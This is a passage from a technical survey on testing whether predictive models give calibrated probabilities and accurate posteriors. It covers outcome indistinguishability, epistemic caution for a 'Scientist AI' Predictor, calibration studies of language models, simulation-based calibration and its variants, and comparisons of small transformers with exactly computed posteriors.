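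*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork et al., 2021) tests a model with a second algorithm, the distinguisher. The distinguisher receives an input together with either the real outcome or an outcome drawn at random with the model's probability. The model passes if no distinguisher in a chosen class can tell the two cases apart much better than chance. A distinguisher that counts heads in the input would easily succeed against a model that always answers 0.5, because real coins with nine heads in ten flips usually land heads again, while the simulated outcomes are heads only half the time.

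The paper defines four levels by what the distinguisher may use. At the lowest level, the distinguisher gets only the input and the outcome. At the second, it also gets the model's forecast for that input, which makes the requirement essentially equivalent to multicalibration. At the third, it can query the model on other inputs, for example to check how the forecast changes when one flip changes. At the fourth, it has the model's code. Dwork and colleagues showed that the more demanding levels can be computationally harder to achieve, and argued from this that auditors of risk-prediction systems should be able to query the system as well as inspect its past forecasts.

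Both notions judge a model's predictions against outcomes. A model that keeps passing as the groups or distinguishers become richer must therefore approach the posterior predictive when the data are simulated from the prior, but P* when the data are real.

### Epistemic caution

Calibration penalises too much confidence and too little confidence alike. For the Scientist AI guardrail, confidently dismissing a harm that P_n takes seriously is the more dangerous error, and Bengio and colleagues have a separate requirement that counts only unwarranted confidence. At level ρ, a query is a failure of epistemic caution in either of two cases:

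- Q is above 1 − ρ/2 while P_n is below 1 − ρ.
- Q is below ρ/2 while P_n is above ρ.

The earlier example, with Q above 0.95 and P_n below 0.9, is the first case at level 0.1. In the mirror case, Q is below 0.05 and P_n is above 0.1, so a Predictor that gave some harm a 3% chance would fail on that query if P_n gave it 20%. An answer of 0.94 where P_n is 0.5 is not a failure at level 0.1, but it is at level 0.2. The full definition covers every level between 0 and 1 and describes the limit of unlimited training. For a Predictor with finite training, one can state a level and a maximum share of failures.

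A model that always answers 0.5 satisfies this definition at every level because it is never confident, so caution has to be measured alongside accuracy. Caution also can't be measured from outcomes alone, because the definition refers to P_n on each query. Suppose Q answers 0.96 to a large set of queries, and P_n is 1 on 92% of them and 0.5 on the other 8%. If outcomes follow P_n, 96% of the statements turn out true and Q looks perfectly calibrated, even though 8% of its answers are failures at level 0.1.

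A bad calibration result is more informative. Suppose the outcomes again followed P_n, but only 80% of the statements that Q put above 0.95 turned out true. P_n would then average 0.8 on those statements, which is possible only if at least one in nine of the answers is a failure. This inference doesn't hold for real outcomes, since P_n itself may have been overconfident.

Bengio and colleagues also describe how to act on Q with a safety margin. If Q is within δ of P_n and lies more than δ inside an interval, then P_n must lie in that interval too. They expect more computing power to reduce δ, but someone would still have to establish its size.

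### Language models before and after post-training

There is plenty of calibration data on current language models, but nobody trained these models toward an explicitly specified posterior, and all the tests compare them with real answers. In this research, "confidence" can mean the probability a model gives to the next word or answer letter, the share of repeated samples that agree, or a number the model states when asked.

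The best-known early result is from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. On multiple-choice questions, the base model, trained only to predict text, assigned probabilities to its answers that closely matched how often they were correct. Post-training, which turns such a model into an assistant, made the match much worse.

A more recent paper, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), found the same pattern in other models when it compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format that ordinary users get added another 2.7 points of ECE.

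Nakkiran and colleagues extended the test to free-form answers. They sampled many answers to each question, had another language model group them by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the tested model's confidence. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would fall into the same group. Across four datasets and models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were reliably calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not, and neither were instruction-tuned models in any answer style.

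Their explanation starts from the log loss. If a model assigns 70% probability to its top answers and is right 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce its loss, and ordinary training should find such an easy improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Long reasoning makes that difficult. They fully prove only one step of this argument and prove weaker statements for the others, though the experiments fit its predictions. If the explanation is right, a small model can be calibrated by matching its confidence to its own limited accuracy, like the forecaster who sees only the tenth flip.

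Post-training can remove this pressure. If a model earns one point for each correct answer, its expected reward is one minus the improper distance penalty from the discussion of scoring rules, so it maximizes this reward by putting all its probability on the most likely answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks create a related incentive by giving zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing is never worse than abstaining.

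The evidence on supervised tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, is mixed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tuned one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in three ways on the same data from seven benchmarks. Its ECE was 0.034 after supervised tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. A third method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, gave a pattern similar to reinforcement learning. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that supervised instruction tuning made several models visibly overconfident on a standard multiple-choice benchmark. The results probably differ because the first study tuned the model on the tasks it later tested, including tasks in which the model judged its own answers, while the second used general instruction data. Log loss encourages calibration on data like the training data,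 but this calibration may not carry over to other questions.

### Forecasts and scientific predictions

A model cannot remember the answer to a question about a future event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 72,000 yes-or-no questions about 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi. Each model received the same news reports and the current market prices, which also served as a baseline.

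| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

The market had the worst calibration of the six but the second-best Brier score, so its prices must have separated likely events from unlikely ones better than most of the models did. The models' figures partly reflect the market, since the models were given its prices. About three quarters of the events were in sport.

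*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used a smaller benchmark from the same exchange, giving five models 300 questions without news or prices. Its results look much worse, with ECEs from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 figure is probably an artefact of the prompt, which requested a yes-or-no answer and then the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 put that probability above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. Only 40% of the questions resolved "yes", yet 65% of its answers were correct, so it must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in "no". On that reading, its average confidence of 80% was about 15 points too high, which is still overconfident but far less so than the reported ECE suggests.

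DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B seem to have made the same mistake less consistently. If their stated probabilities were converted into yes-or-no answers, roughly 46% to 52% would be correct, but the models actually got 64% to 67% of the questions right. Only the result for Claude Opus 4.5 can be accepted more or less as reported. Its probabilities were spread almost evenly over the ten bins, so a perfectly calibrated model would have had an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, half the ECE Nel measured. Of the 20 events it gave a probability above 90%, 14 happened.

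When models predict scientific results, their confidence can have poor resolution, meaning that it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about the results of physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025. The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. Each also rated their confidence and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they judged infeasible and about 80% of those they judged feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time even when both of their ratings were very high. The ratings ran from 1 to 5 and were not probabilities, so the experiment shows that the models' ratings had poor resolution but cannot establish calibration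 in the strict sense.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a newer model on open mathematical problems. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly formulated. Over about three weeks, the model settled 9 of the remaining 87 (10%), while its average stated probability was 62%. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would score.

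Applying Murphy's formula to the results in their five confidence bands gives approximately

0.35 = 0.267 (calibration error) − 0.010 (resolution) + 0.093 (uncertainty)

Nearly all the avoidable error was therefore in calibration. The probabilities carried some information, since the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70. But with so few successes, chance alone would produce a resolution of about 0.004, and several of the solved problems were closely linked. The model also chose the problems itself, so the experiment contains no evidence about conjectures to which it would have given a low probability of success. This selection doesn't explain the overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster stays calibrated when someone keeps only its higher forecasts.

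## Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests a method's whole posterior for a parameter, such as a coin's bias θ. Calibration tests compare probabilities with outcomes, but θ never appears as an outcome. SBC therefore uses simulated data, for which the computer draws θ from the prior and records it. The method computes a posterior from the simulated data, and SBC checks where the true θ ranks among random draws from that posterior.

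This test requires a posterior for θ, so it can't be applied directly to a network that only predicts the next flip. The network can instead be trained to output a probability density over θ, with a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the density at the true value. The exact posterior has the lowest expected loss, for the same reason as before. This method is called neural posterior estimation. It is a form of simulation-based inference, which scientists use when they can simulate a process but can't calculate the likelihood of their data.

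### Why the ranks are uniform

The simulator draws θ from the prior and then draws data y given θ. Bayes' rule gives another way to write the joint probability of the pair:

p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(y) p(θ | y)

The right-hand side describes drawing the data first and then drawing θ from the exact posterior. Given the data, the true θ is therefore a random draw from the exact posterior. This is why the true values of θ among simulated coins with seven heads in ten flips follow Beta(8, 4).

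Suppose the method under test returns the exact posterior, and we take 99 independent draws from it. Together with the true θ, that makes 100 draws from the same distribution, so the rank of the true θ, meaning the number of the 99 draws that lie below it, is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. This is true for every dataset, so it is also true of all the simulated datasets together.

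Averaging the same equation over datasets shows that exact posteriors average to the prior. For ten flips, the eleven possible head counts are equally likely, and the average of the eleven posteriors, Beta(1, 11) through Beta(11, 1), is the uniform prior. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) presented this property as the basis of SBC, but *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed that it is separate from the condition SBC checks.

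A network that swaps heads and tails illustrates the difference. It returns Beta(4, 8) after seven heads and Beta(8, 4) after three. Its posteriors still average to the uniform prior, because it returns the same eleven distributions as exact inference, each equally often. But the true θ tends to lie above most of the draws when heads outnumber tails and below most of them when tails outnumber heads, so the ranks cluster at both ends and the network fails SBC.

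### The algorithm

Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed a test of this kind in 2006. They computed the fraction of posterior draws below the true parameter and tested whether these fractions were uniform between 0 and 1. With a limited number of draws they can't be exactly uniform, because only certain fractions are possible. The test also converted each fraction to a normal score, which is infinite when the fraction is 0 or 1. Talts and colleagues showed that a correct linear regression could appear to fail for these reasons. Their algorithm uses whole-number ranks instead:

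1. Draw a true parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset with that parameter.
3. Run the method on the dataset and take L independent draws from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of the L draws are below the true parameter. This is the rank.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Each parameter gets its own histogram. The draws must be independent. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard method, usually produces dependent draws because it moves through the parameter values step by step, so testers keep only a spaced-out selection of them. Neural posterior estimators can usually produce independent draws directly.

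Suppose we simulate 1,000 datasets, take 99 draws for each, and sort the 100 possible ranks into 20 bins of five. Each bin should hold about 50 datasets, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. Talts and colleagues draw a band on the histogram that should contain 99% of the bars, here from roughly 33 to 69. Even a perfect method has nearly a one-in-five chance of producing at least one bar outside the band, so a single such bar is weak evidence of miscalibration.

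The shape of the histogram is more informative. The table gives the expected counts in the two end bins when every posterior is Gaussian and has the same error:

| Error in the posterior | Shape of the histogram | Lowest ranks | Highest ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flat | 50 | 50 |
| Half the correct width | U-shaped | about 200 | about 200 |
| Twice the correct width | Humped | about 1 | about 1 |
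| Centred half a standard deviation too low | Sloping upwards | about 16 | about 125 |

A posterior that is too narrow often has nearly all of its draws on one side of the true value, which fills the end bins. If it is half the correct width, its 90% interval extends only 0.82 of the correct standard deviation on either side of the centre and misses the true value about 41% of the time instead of 10%. A posterior that is too wide has draws on both sides of the true value, so the ranks gather in the middle. A posterior that is too low shifts the ranks of the true values upward.

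*Validating Uncertainty Propagation Approaches for Two-Stage Bayesian Spatial Models Using Simulation-Based Calibration* (Villejo, Martino and colleagues, 2025) used SBC to show that a common statistical shortcut underestimates uncertainty. Researchers studying the link between humidity and dengue cases, for instance, understate their uncertainty about the link if they estimate humidity across a region and then treat the estimate as a measurement. Repeating the dengue analysis with many plausible humidity maps fixed the problem.

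A failure doesn't show which component is at fault. Talts and colleagues simulated data with a prior ten times as wide as the one they used for inference, and the histogram was U-shaped even though the computation was accurate. A network trained with one prior and tested with another would fail in the same way, however well it approximated the posterior under its training prior.

Small errors can also go unnoticed. If every posterior in the run of 1,000 datasets were 10% too narrow, the end bins would hold about 69 datasets each, at the edge of the band. Plots of the cumulative distribution of the ranks are more sensitive. When Talts and colleagues tested a fast approximation on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, all the bars were within the band, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks.

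### Passing without using the data

Suppose a network ignores the flips and always returns the uniform prior. The true θ also comes from the uniform prior, so its rank among the network's draws is uniformly distributed, and the network passes. A network that returns the correct posterior given only the tenth flip also passes. More generally, Modrák and colleagues proved that a method can ignore any part of the data and still pass on every parameter if it returns the correct posterior given the rest.

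The errors cancel out across datasets, so the rank histogram over all of them is flat. Among coins with seven heads in ten flips, 89% have a θ above 0.5, so the true value usually ranks in the upper half of the prior draws. Coins with three heads are equally common, and 89% of them have a θ below 0.5, which usually puts the true value in the lower half.

Modrák and colleagues showed that SBC can detect this failure, which many researchers had thought impossible, if the tester ranks a quantity that depends on the data as well as on the parameter. They recommend the likelihood. If the coin gives seven heads and three tails, the tester computes θ⁷(1 − θ)³ for the true θ and for each of the 99 draws, and ranks those numbers instead of the values of θ. The ranks are still uniform for an exact posterior, because the argument about 100 draws from one distribution applies to any function of θ and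 the data.

For the network that returns the prior, the ranks are now too high on every dataset, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. This happens because the true θ tends to fit the flips better than draws from the prior do. On average, the true θ has a higher likelihood than about 92% of the prior draws after ten heads and about 77% after five heads. The correct figure is 50% in both cases.

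Modrák and colleagues tested this on a model with two unknown means and three observations. When the method returned the prior, they could detect the error using the likelihood after a handful of simulated datasets. When the method ignored one observation, about 20 datasets were enough. Using the likelihood, they also detected a method that got each mean's posterior right but missed the correlation between the two means, an error that the separate histograms can't show.

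In principle, for any wrong posterior, some data-dependent quantity will expose the error. Modrák and colleagues proved that the ratio of the correct posterior density to the computed one always works, but calculating it requires the correct posterior. The likelihood is a practical substitute, but it can be slow to reveal errors. When a method ignored one observation out of 20, the discrepancy in the likelihood of the full dataset was still small after 1,000 simulations, though the likelihood of the ignored observation alone exposed the problem fairly quickly. In another example, based on a question from users of the statistical software Stan, an exponent in the code was off by one, and the ranks of one parameter revealed this much sooner than the likelihood did.

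Testers therefore have to choose several quantities, and each one added raises the chance of a false alarm. Modrák and colleagues could still construct wrong posteriors that passed a given list of quantities, but they found it hard to think of an accidental programming mistake that would pass if the list included the likelihood. It is less clear that the same is true of trained networks, whose errors come from optimisation and not from mistakes in code.

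### Random reference points and classifiers

In simulation-based inference, the likelihood is usually unavailable, and there may be thousands of parameters, for instance when the unknown is an image. SBC ranks one number at a time, so it can miss errors in how the parameters depend on each other.

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test called TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points) that needs only posterior draws and works in any number of dimensions. For each simulated dataset, the tester picks a reference point among the possible parameter values and computes the fraction of posterior draws that are closer to it than the true parameter is. This fraction is the usual simulation-based calibration rank, applied to distance from the reference point, so it is uniformly distributed if the posterior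 is exact.

The usual plot shows coverage, the share of datasets in which a region contains the true parameter, against the nominal level. If regions meant to contain the true parameter 90% of the time do so only 80% of the time, the posterior is overconfident and the curve falls below the diagonal. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* reduces this curve to one number, the average gap between nominal and actual coverage over all levels.

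Lemos and colleagues proved that the computed posterior is exact if the coverage is correct for every way of choosing reference points as a function of the data. If the reference points don't depend on the data, a network that returns the prior passes, because the true parameter and the network's draws all come from the prior. But suppose the reference point is 1 when most flips are heads and 0 otherwise. After seven heads, on average only a third of the prior draws are closer to 1 than the true θ is, so the network fails. Nobody can try every choice of reference points, so passing one TARP test is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest.

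The number of simulated datasets also limits how small a calibration error a test can detect. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) reports an excellent TARP result from 200 simulated datasets. With 200 datasets, the estimate of coverage at the 90% level has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If a one-dimensional Gaussian posterior were 10% too narrow, its 90% interval would have 86% coverage, and a test of this size could easily miss the difference.

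Another approach is to train a classifier to tell true parameters from draws from the computed posterior. The classifier receives each parameter paired with a dataset. Half the pairs contain the true parameter, and the rest contain a draw from the posterior computed for that dataset. If the posterior is exact, no classifier can do better than chance. The classifier is much like the distinguisher in outcome indistinguishability, except that it tests hidden parameters instead of outcomes. It also detects a method that ignores the data. For the network that always returns the uniform prior, the best possible classifier would be right about 77% of the time, since a high θ paired with mostly tails is probably one of the network's draws.

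These tests average over all simulated datasets, so a good overall result can hide a bad posterior for the dataset of interest. Linhart and colleagues proposed a local classifier test in 2023 to address this. The tester trains the classifier on simulated pairs as before, then applies it only to posterior draws for that dataset. If the posterior is exact for that dataset, a good classifier should give a probability close to 0.5 for every draw. A weak classifier also gives probabilities close to 0.5, so a pass is convincing only to the extent that the classifier can detect known errors.

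### Testing around the observed data

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts SBC to a particular dataset. Suppose we have observed seven heads in ten real flips and want to know whether a network's posterior is reliable for that data. We draw a value of θ from the network's posterior, simulate ten more flips with it, and give the network all twenty flips. Then we rank the drawn θ among draws from the network's new posterior. We repeat this procedure, and the ranks should be uniform for the same reason as in ordinary SBC, except that the posterior after the real flips replaces the prior.

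One test of posterior SBC used a model that estimates the averages of 50 groups from five observations each. The model has two mathematically equivalent forms, and MCMC has trouble with each on different kinds of data. Ordinary SBC with 500 simulated datasets found no problem with either form, because the datasets that cause trouble were too rare under the prior to affect the overall histogram. Posterior SBC showed that one form was unreliable when the groups differed a lot and the noise was small, and the other when the groups were nearly identical and the noise was large.

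Ordinary SBC can also indicate a calibration problem that doesn't matter for the data at hand. Säilynoja and colleagues fitted a predator-prey model to records of hare and lynx pelts from 1900 to 1920. Ordinary SBC suggested a calibration problem, but much of the prior described populations very unlike the real ones. Posterior SBC found no problem near the real data.

Their third example used neural posterior estimators for two models of how people make quick decisions, with data that included brain recordings. Both networks passed ordinary SBC. But when the researchers started from two real datasets, one network had minor problems on one dataset, and the other network was badly miscalibrated on both for one parameter, the average time the brain takes to encode what it sees. SBC with MCMC can take hours because every simulated dataset needs a new fit, but a trained network returns a posterior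 almost instantly, so the whole test takes a few seconds.

Posterior SBC can miss errors in a posterior because it draws the true parameter values from that same posterior. Suppose someone meant to train a network with a uniform prior but used Beta(5, 5), and the network updates that prior perfectly. After seven heads in ten flips, it returns Beta(12, 8) instead of Beta(8, 4). Posterior SBC draws θ from Beta(12, 8), and the network updates correctly from there, so the ranks are uniform. Ordinary SBC with the uniform prior would reveal the mistake with enough simulations. The two tests are therefore complementary, and Säilynoja and colleagues describe passing posterior SBC as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a posterior.

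### Overconfident posteriors in practice

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured coverage for the main methods of simulation-based inference, neural and older ones. They tested them on seven simulators, including models of particle collisions, the spread of an infection, and streams of stars disturbed by dark matter. Every method could produce overconfident posteriors.

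This result is directly relevant to the case for Scientist AI. Neural posterior estimation also has an objective whose only optimum is the posterior, yet its networks produced credible regions that contained the truth less often than they should have. The networks of 2021 were small, and more training might well have helped, but someone would still need SBC or a coverage test to find out.

Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should worry more about overconfidence than about inexactness itself. A region that is too small can rule out the true value and mislead research, while one that is too large only delays a conclusion. They give an example in which a classifier distinguishes two approximations from the exact posterior equally well, although one is too narrow and the other too wide. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats the argument and concludes that avoiding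 overconfidence is a more realistic goal than a perfect approximation. Bengio and colleagues express the same preference when they call for the Predictor to be epistemically cautious.

A method that simply returns the prior can meet this standard, since the prior has perfect coverage on simulated data. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how much the posterior improves on the prior. They found that averaging the posteriors of several networks raised coverage on average. A likely reason is that averaging posteriors concentrated on different values produces a wider distribution.

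All of these results assume that the simulator is correct. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when it isn't. In one example, the simulator described a pendulum without friction, but the observed data came from a pendulum with friction. The missing friction mostly affected estimates of the size of the swing and left estimates of its frequency accurate. A network could pass SBC on the frictionless simulator and still be wrong about the size of the swing, because the training and test data would both leave out friction.

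To correct such errors, Ruhlmann and colleagues used 10 to 1,000 pairs, each with a known parameter and a realistic observation. In a wind tunnel, for instance, experimenters can set the angle of a hatch and record the air pressure, so they know the true angle that a network should infer. A second network learned from these pairs how to adjust the original posteriors. SBC on separate pairs showed that calibration improved as the number of correction pairs grew.

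As with calibration on real outcomes, a network that matched P_n exactly could fail SBC on real pairs if P_n was wrong. Real pairs are also hard to collect. With only 50 pairs, a 90% interval that actually covers the truth 80% of the time would contain it in about 40 cases instead of 45, and that difference could be due to chance.

### A prior and a simulator

SBC requires a prior to draw from and a simulator that turns each draw into data. Both are available for coins and pendulums. For the Predictor, each draw would be a causal model of the world, and the simulator would have to generate the measurements, web pages and other records that such a world would contain.

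A language model can generate its own test data. Testers could ask it to invent a situation with a hidden cause and write the evidence people in that situation would see. They would then show it only the evidence in a fresh conversation and sample its answers about the cause many times. If the causes are numbers, testers can rank each original cause among the sampled answers, breaking ties at random.

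Uniform ranks would be evidence that the model's answers are consistent with the scenarios it generates, a form of coherence, but they wouldn't show that its prior is the intended one. A model that generated only coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and computed the correct posterior for them, would pass this test even if its developers wanted a uniform prior.

A failure would be more informative, because it would mean that the model's stories and answers don't follow from any single joint distribution and so can't both be correct under the intended prior. The stories alone could still be at fault, since a model might reason well about evidence but be poor at inventing realistic cases. To test the answers against an intended prior, developers have to write the simulator themselves, which limits them to worlds simple enough to program.

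## Comparison with exactly computed posteriors

Tests with held-out outcomes and simulated parameters check a posterior indirectly, through what should be true on average if it is correct. For some problems, a computer can calculate the correct posterior, and testers can compare the network's answer with it one query at a time, as with the value of 8/12 for the coin. A posterior used as the standard in this way is called a reference posterior. The comparison isolates approximation error because neither luck in the outcomes nor a bad prior affects it. But nobody can compute a reference posterior for most of the queries Scientist AI would face, so the relevance of these tests depends on whether results from small problems carry over to large ones.

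### Making a reference posterior

A reference posterior takes the least computation when it has a formula, as it does for the coin. Linear regression also has one if the prior on its weights is Gaussian and the noise is Gaussian with a known variance. So do the Gaussian processes that Kang and colleagues used, but most models don't.

When there are few enough hypotheses, a computer can apply Bayes' rule to every one of them. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu et al., 2022) did this for the 29,281 possible causal diagrams of five variables. These diagrams are directed acyclic graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The network under test built a graph one arrow at a time. It was trained so that its probability of finishing with a given graph would be proportional to that graph's prior times its likelihood. The network's probabilities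 for individual arrows closely matched the exact posterior probabilities.

Bengio was a co-author, and the experiment is closer to the plan for the Predictor than the coin experiments are, because the network learned the posterior for one fixed dataset instead of learning to update on many simulated ones. But enumerating every graph soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows, since six variables allow 3.8 million graphs and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸.

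Feder and Urbanke combined the two methods for the source with a hidden code linking symbols to pairs. They used a formula to handle the unknown transition probabilities and summed over all possible codes.

When neither method works, the usual reference is a long MCMC run, whose draws approach the posterior as the run gets longer. It is hard to know when to stop. Researchers start several runs from different points and check that they agree, but all the runs can miss the same region.

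In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues applied this approach at an extreme scale to the weights of an image classifier. The runs needed hundreds of specialised chips and tens of millions of passes over the training data, although the network was small even then. The researchers used the result as a reference for approximations that needed less computation. Ensembles of ordinary trained networks made predictions closer to the reference than standard variational inference did, although only variational inference was designed to approximate the posterior. The ensembles' predictions still differed clearly from the reference.

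Bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams introduced in 2015, can bound the error in such a reference when the data are simulated. Like SBC, it relies on the fact that the parameter used to simulate a dataset is an exact draw from the posterior. With that draw, the method can estimate the probability of the data, averaged over the prior, from above and below.

If the prior on a coin's probability of heads, θ, is uniform, the probability of seven heads and three tails in a particular order is 1/1320, and its natural logarithm is −7.19. Estimating this logarithm by averaging the log-likelihood of the flips over draws of θ from the prior gives −10.00 on average, which is too low because an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. Drawing θ from the exact posterior instead gives −6.55, which is too high. The gap of 3.45 nats equals the sum of the KL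 divergences between the prior and the posterior in both directions, so it measures how poorly draws from the prior substitute for draws from the posterior.

The full method places many intermediate distributions between the prior and the posterior and uses MCMC to move draws through them in both directions. The two estimates converge as the number of steps increases. Grosse, Ancha and Roy showed in 2016 that the average gap is an upper bound on the two-way KL divergence between the sampler's output and the posterior. An average gap of 0.01 nats would guarantee a very accurate reference on that kind of simulated data. Testers don't have an exact posterior draw for real data, so they can only check the sampler on simulated data that resemble the real data.

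### Measuring the distance

Testers also need a measure of how far the network's distribution is from the reference. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the next flip, answers of 0.70 and 2/3 are 0.033 apart. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Beliefs about θ show how much the two measures can disagree:

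| Two beliefs about θ | Total variation | Wasserstein | Best classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 4) and Beta(80, 40) | about 0.5 | about 0.07 | about 75% |
| Certainty that θ = 0.66 and certainty that θ = 0.67 | 1 | 0.01 | 100% |
| θ is 0.2 or 0.8, with the chance of 0.8 at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 50.05% |

Total variation ignores how far apart values are, so it treats 0.66 and 0.67 as completely different. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart they are, but with several parameters it depends on their units, and estimating it in high dimensions takes a very large number of draws. Both measures barely change in response to the third difference, a hundredfold error in a small probability like the one in the earlier accident example.

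The classifier two-sample test, in the last column, works like the classifier test for simulated parameters, but compares the network's draws with draws from the reference. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new draws. The best possible accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance. Here too, a weak classifier can miss real differences. In high dimensions, a strong classifier can make small errors look large because it combines them. If a posterior has 100 independent Gaussian parameters and each is off by a fifth of a standard deviation, the best classifier is right 84% of the time using all of them, but only 54% of the time using only one.

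Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also uses draws, along with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two draws are:

MMD² = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as the draws get further apart, and the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. But the size of the MMD depends on the width of the kernel. For the second pair in the table, a width of 0.1 gives an MMD of 0.10, while a width of 0.001 gives 1.41, the largest value possible. A poor choice of kernel can also hide a difference completely. If the similarity is the product of the two draws, the MMD compares only the means, so it is zero for Beta(8, 4) and Beta(80, 40).

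Some studies compare only the entropy of the network's predictions with the correct entropy. This can miss a large error, since a prediction of 1/3 for heads has the correct entropy even when the correct probability is 2/3.

### Small transformers against known posteriors

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested networks on tasks that have a known posterior and far too many possible versions to memorise. They call these tasks Bayesian wind tunnels.

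In one task, a hidden code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner from the same set. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the partner of a new symbol. The exact answer gives equal probability to every partner not yet used, so after 17 pairs three candidates remain, each with probability 1/3. There are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ codes, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of the correct entropy on average over 2,000 new codes.

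Another task used a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state jumps at random among five values and influences the symbol that appears at each step. The input began with an encoding of the jump and symbol probabilities, so the network had to track the state but didn't have to learn how it behaved. A 2.68-million-parameter transformer had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits.

Since entropy alone can mislead, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. For the hidden Markov task they report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. These two figures can't describe the same predictions, because Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to √(KL/2), which is about 0.007 here. The figures for the code task conflict in the same way, though less severely.

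The entropy error also varied a lot between networks. In a comparison of architectures, another transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task, roughly 650 times that of the first network, which, according to the paper, was optimised for the task. The results still show that small transformers can get close to these posteriors, with a total variation distance of perhaps 2%, but they don't support the paper's description of the match as near machine precision.

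The match was looser when the unknowns were continuous. For a regression with three unknown weights and six examples, an 857,000-parameter transformer's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the exact predictive distribution. Kang and colleagues varied the number of attention layers from 2 to 32 and the number of output bins from 16 to 256, and found that the total variation distance from the exact answer fell steadily as either increased.

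Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, studied how the error depends on the amount of training. They used squared loss, for which the best prediction is the posterior mean, and split the expected loss into two parts:

expected loss = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the posterior mean. The posterior variance is the uncertainty left after exact inference, and it plays the same role as the entropy floor for log loss. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, the Bayes gap has a proven upper limit that falls as the number of training problems and the number of examples per problem increase.

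They then trained an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression problems whose posteriors can be computed exactly. A formula combining the number of problems with the number of examples explained 91% of the variation in the Bayes gap, while neither number explained more than 3% by itself. With enough training, the network's error closely followed that of exact inference. Since the Bayes gap compares only means, it can't show whether the network's uncertainty was also correct.

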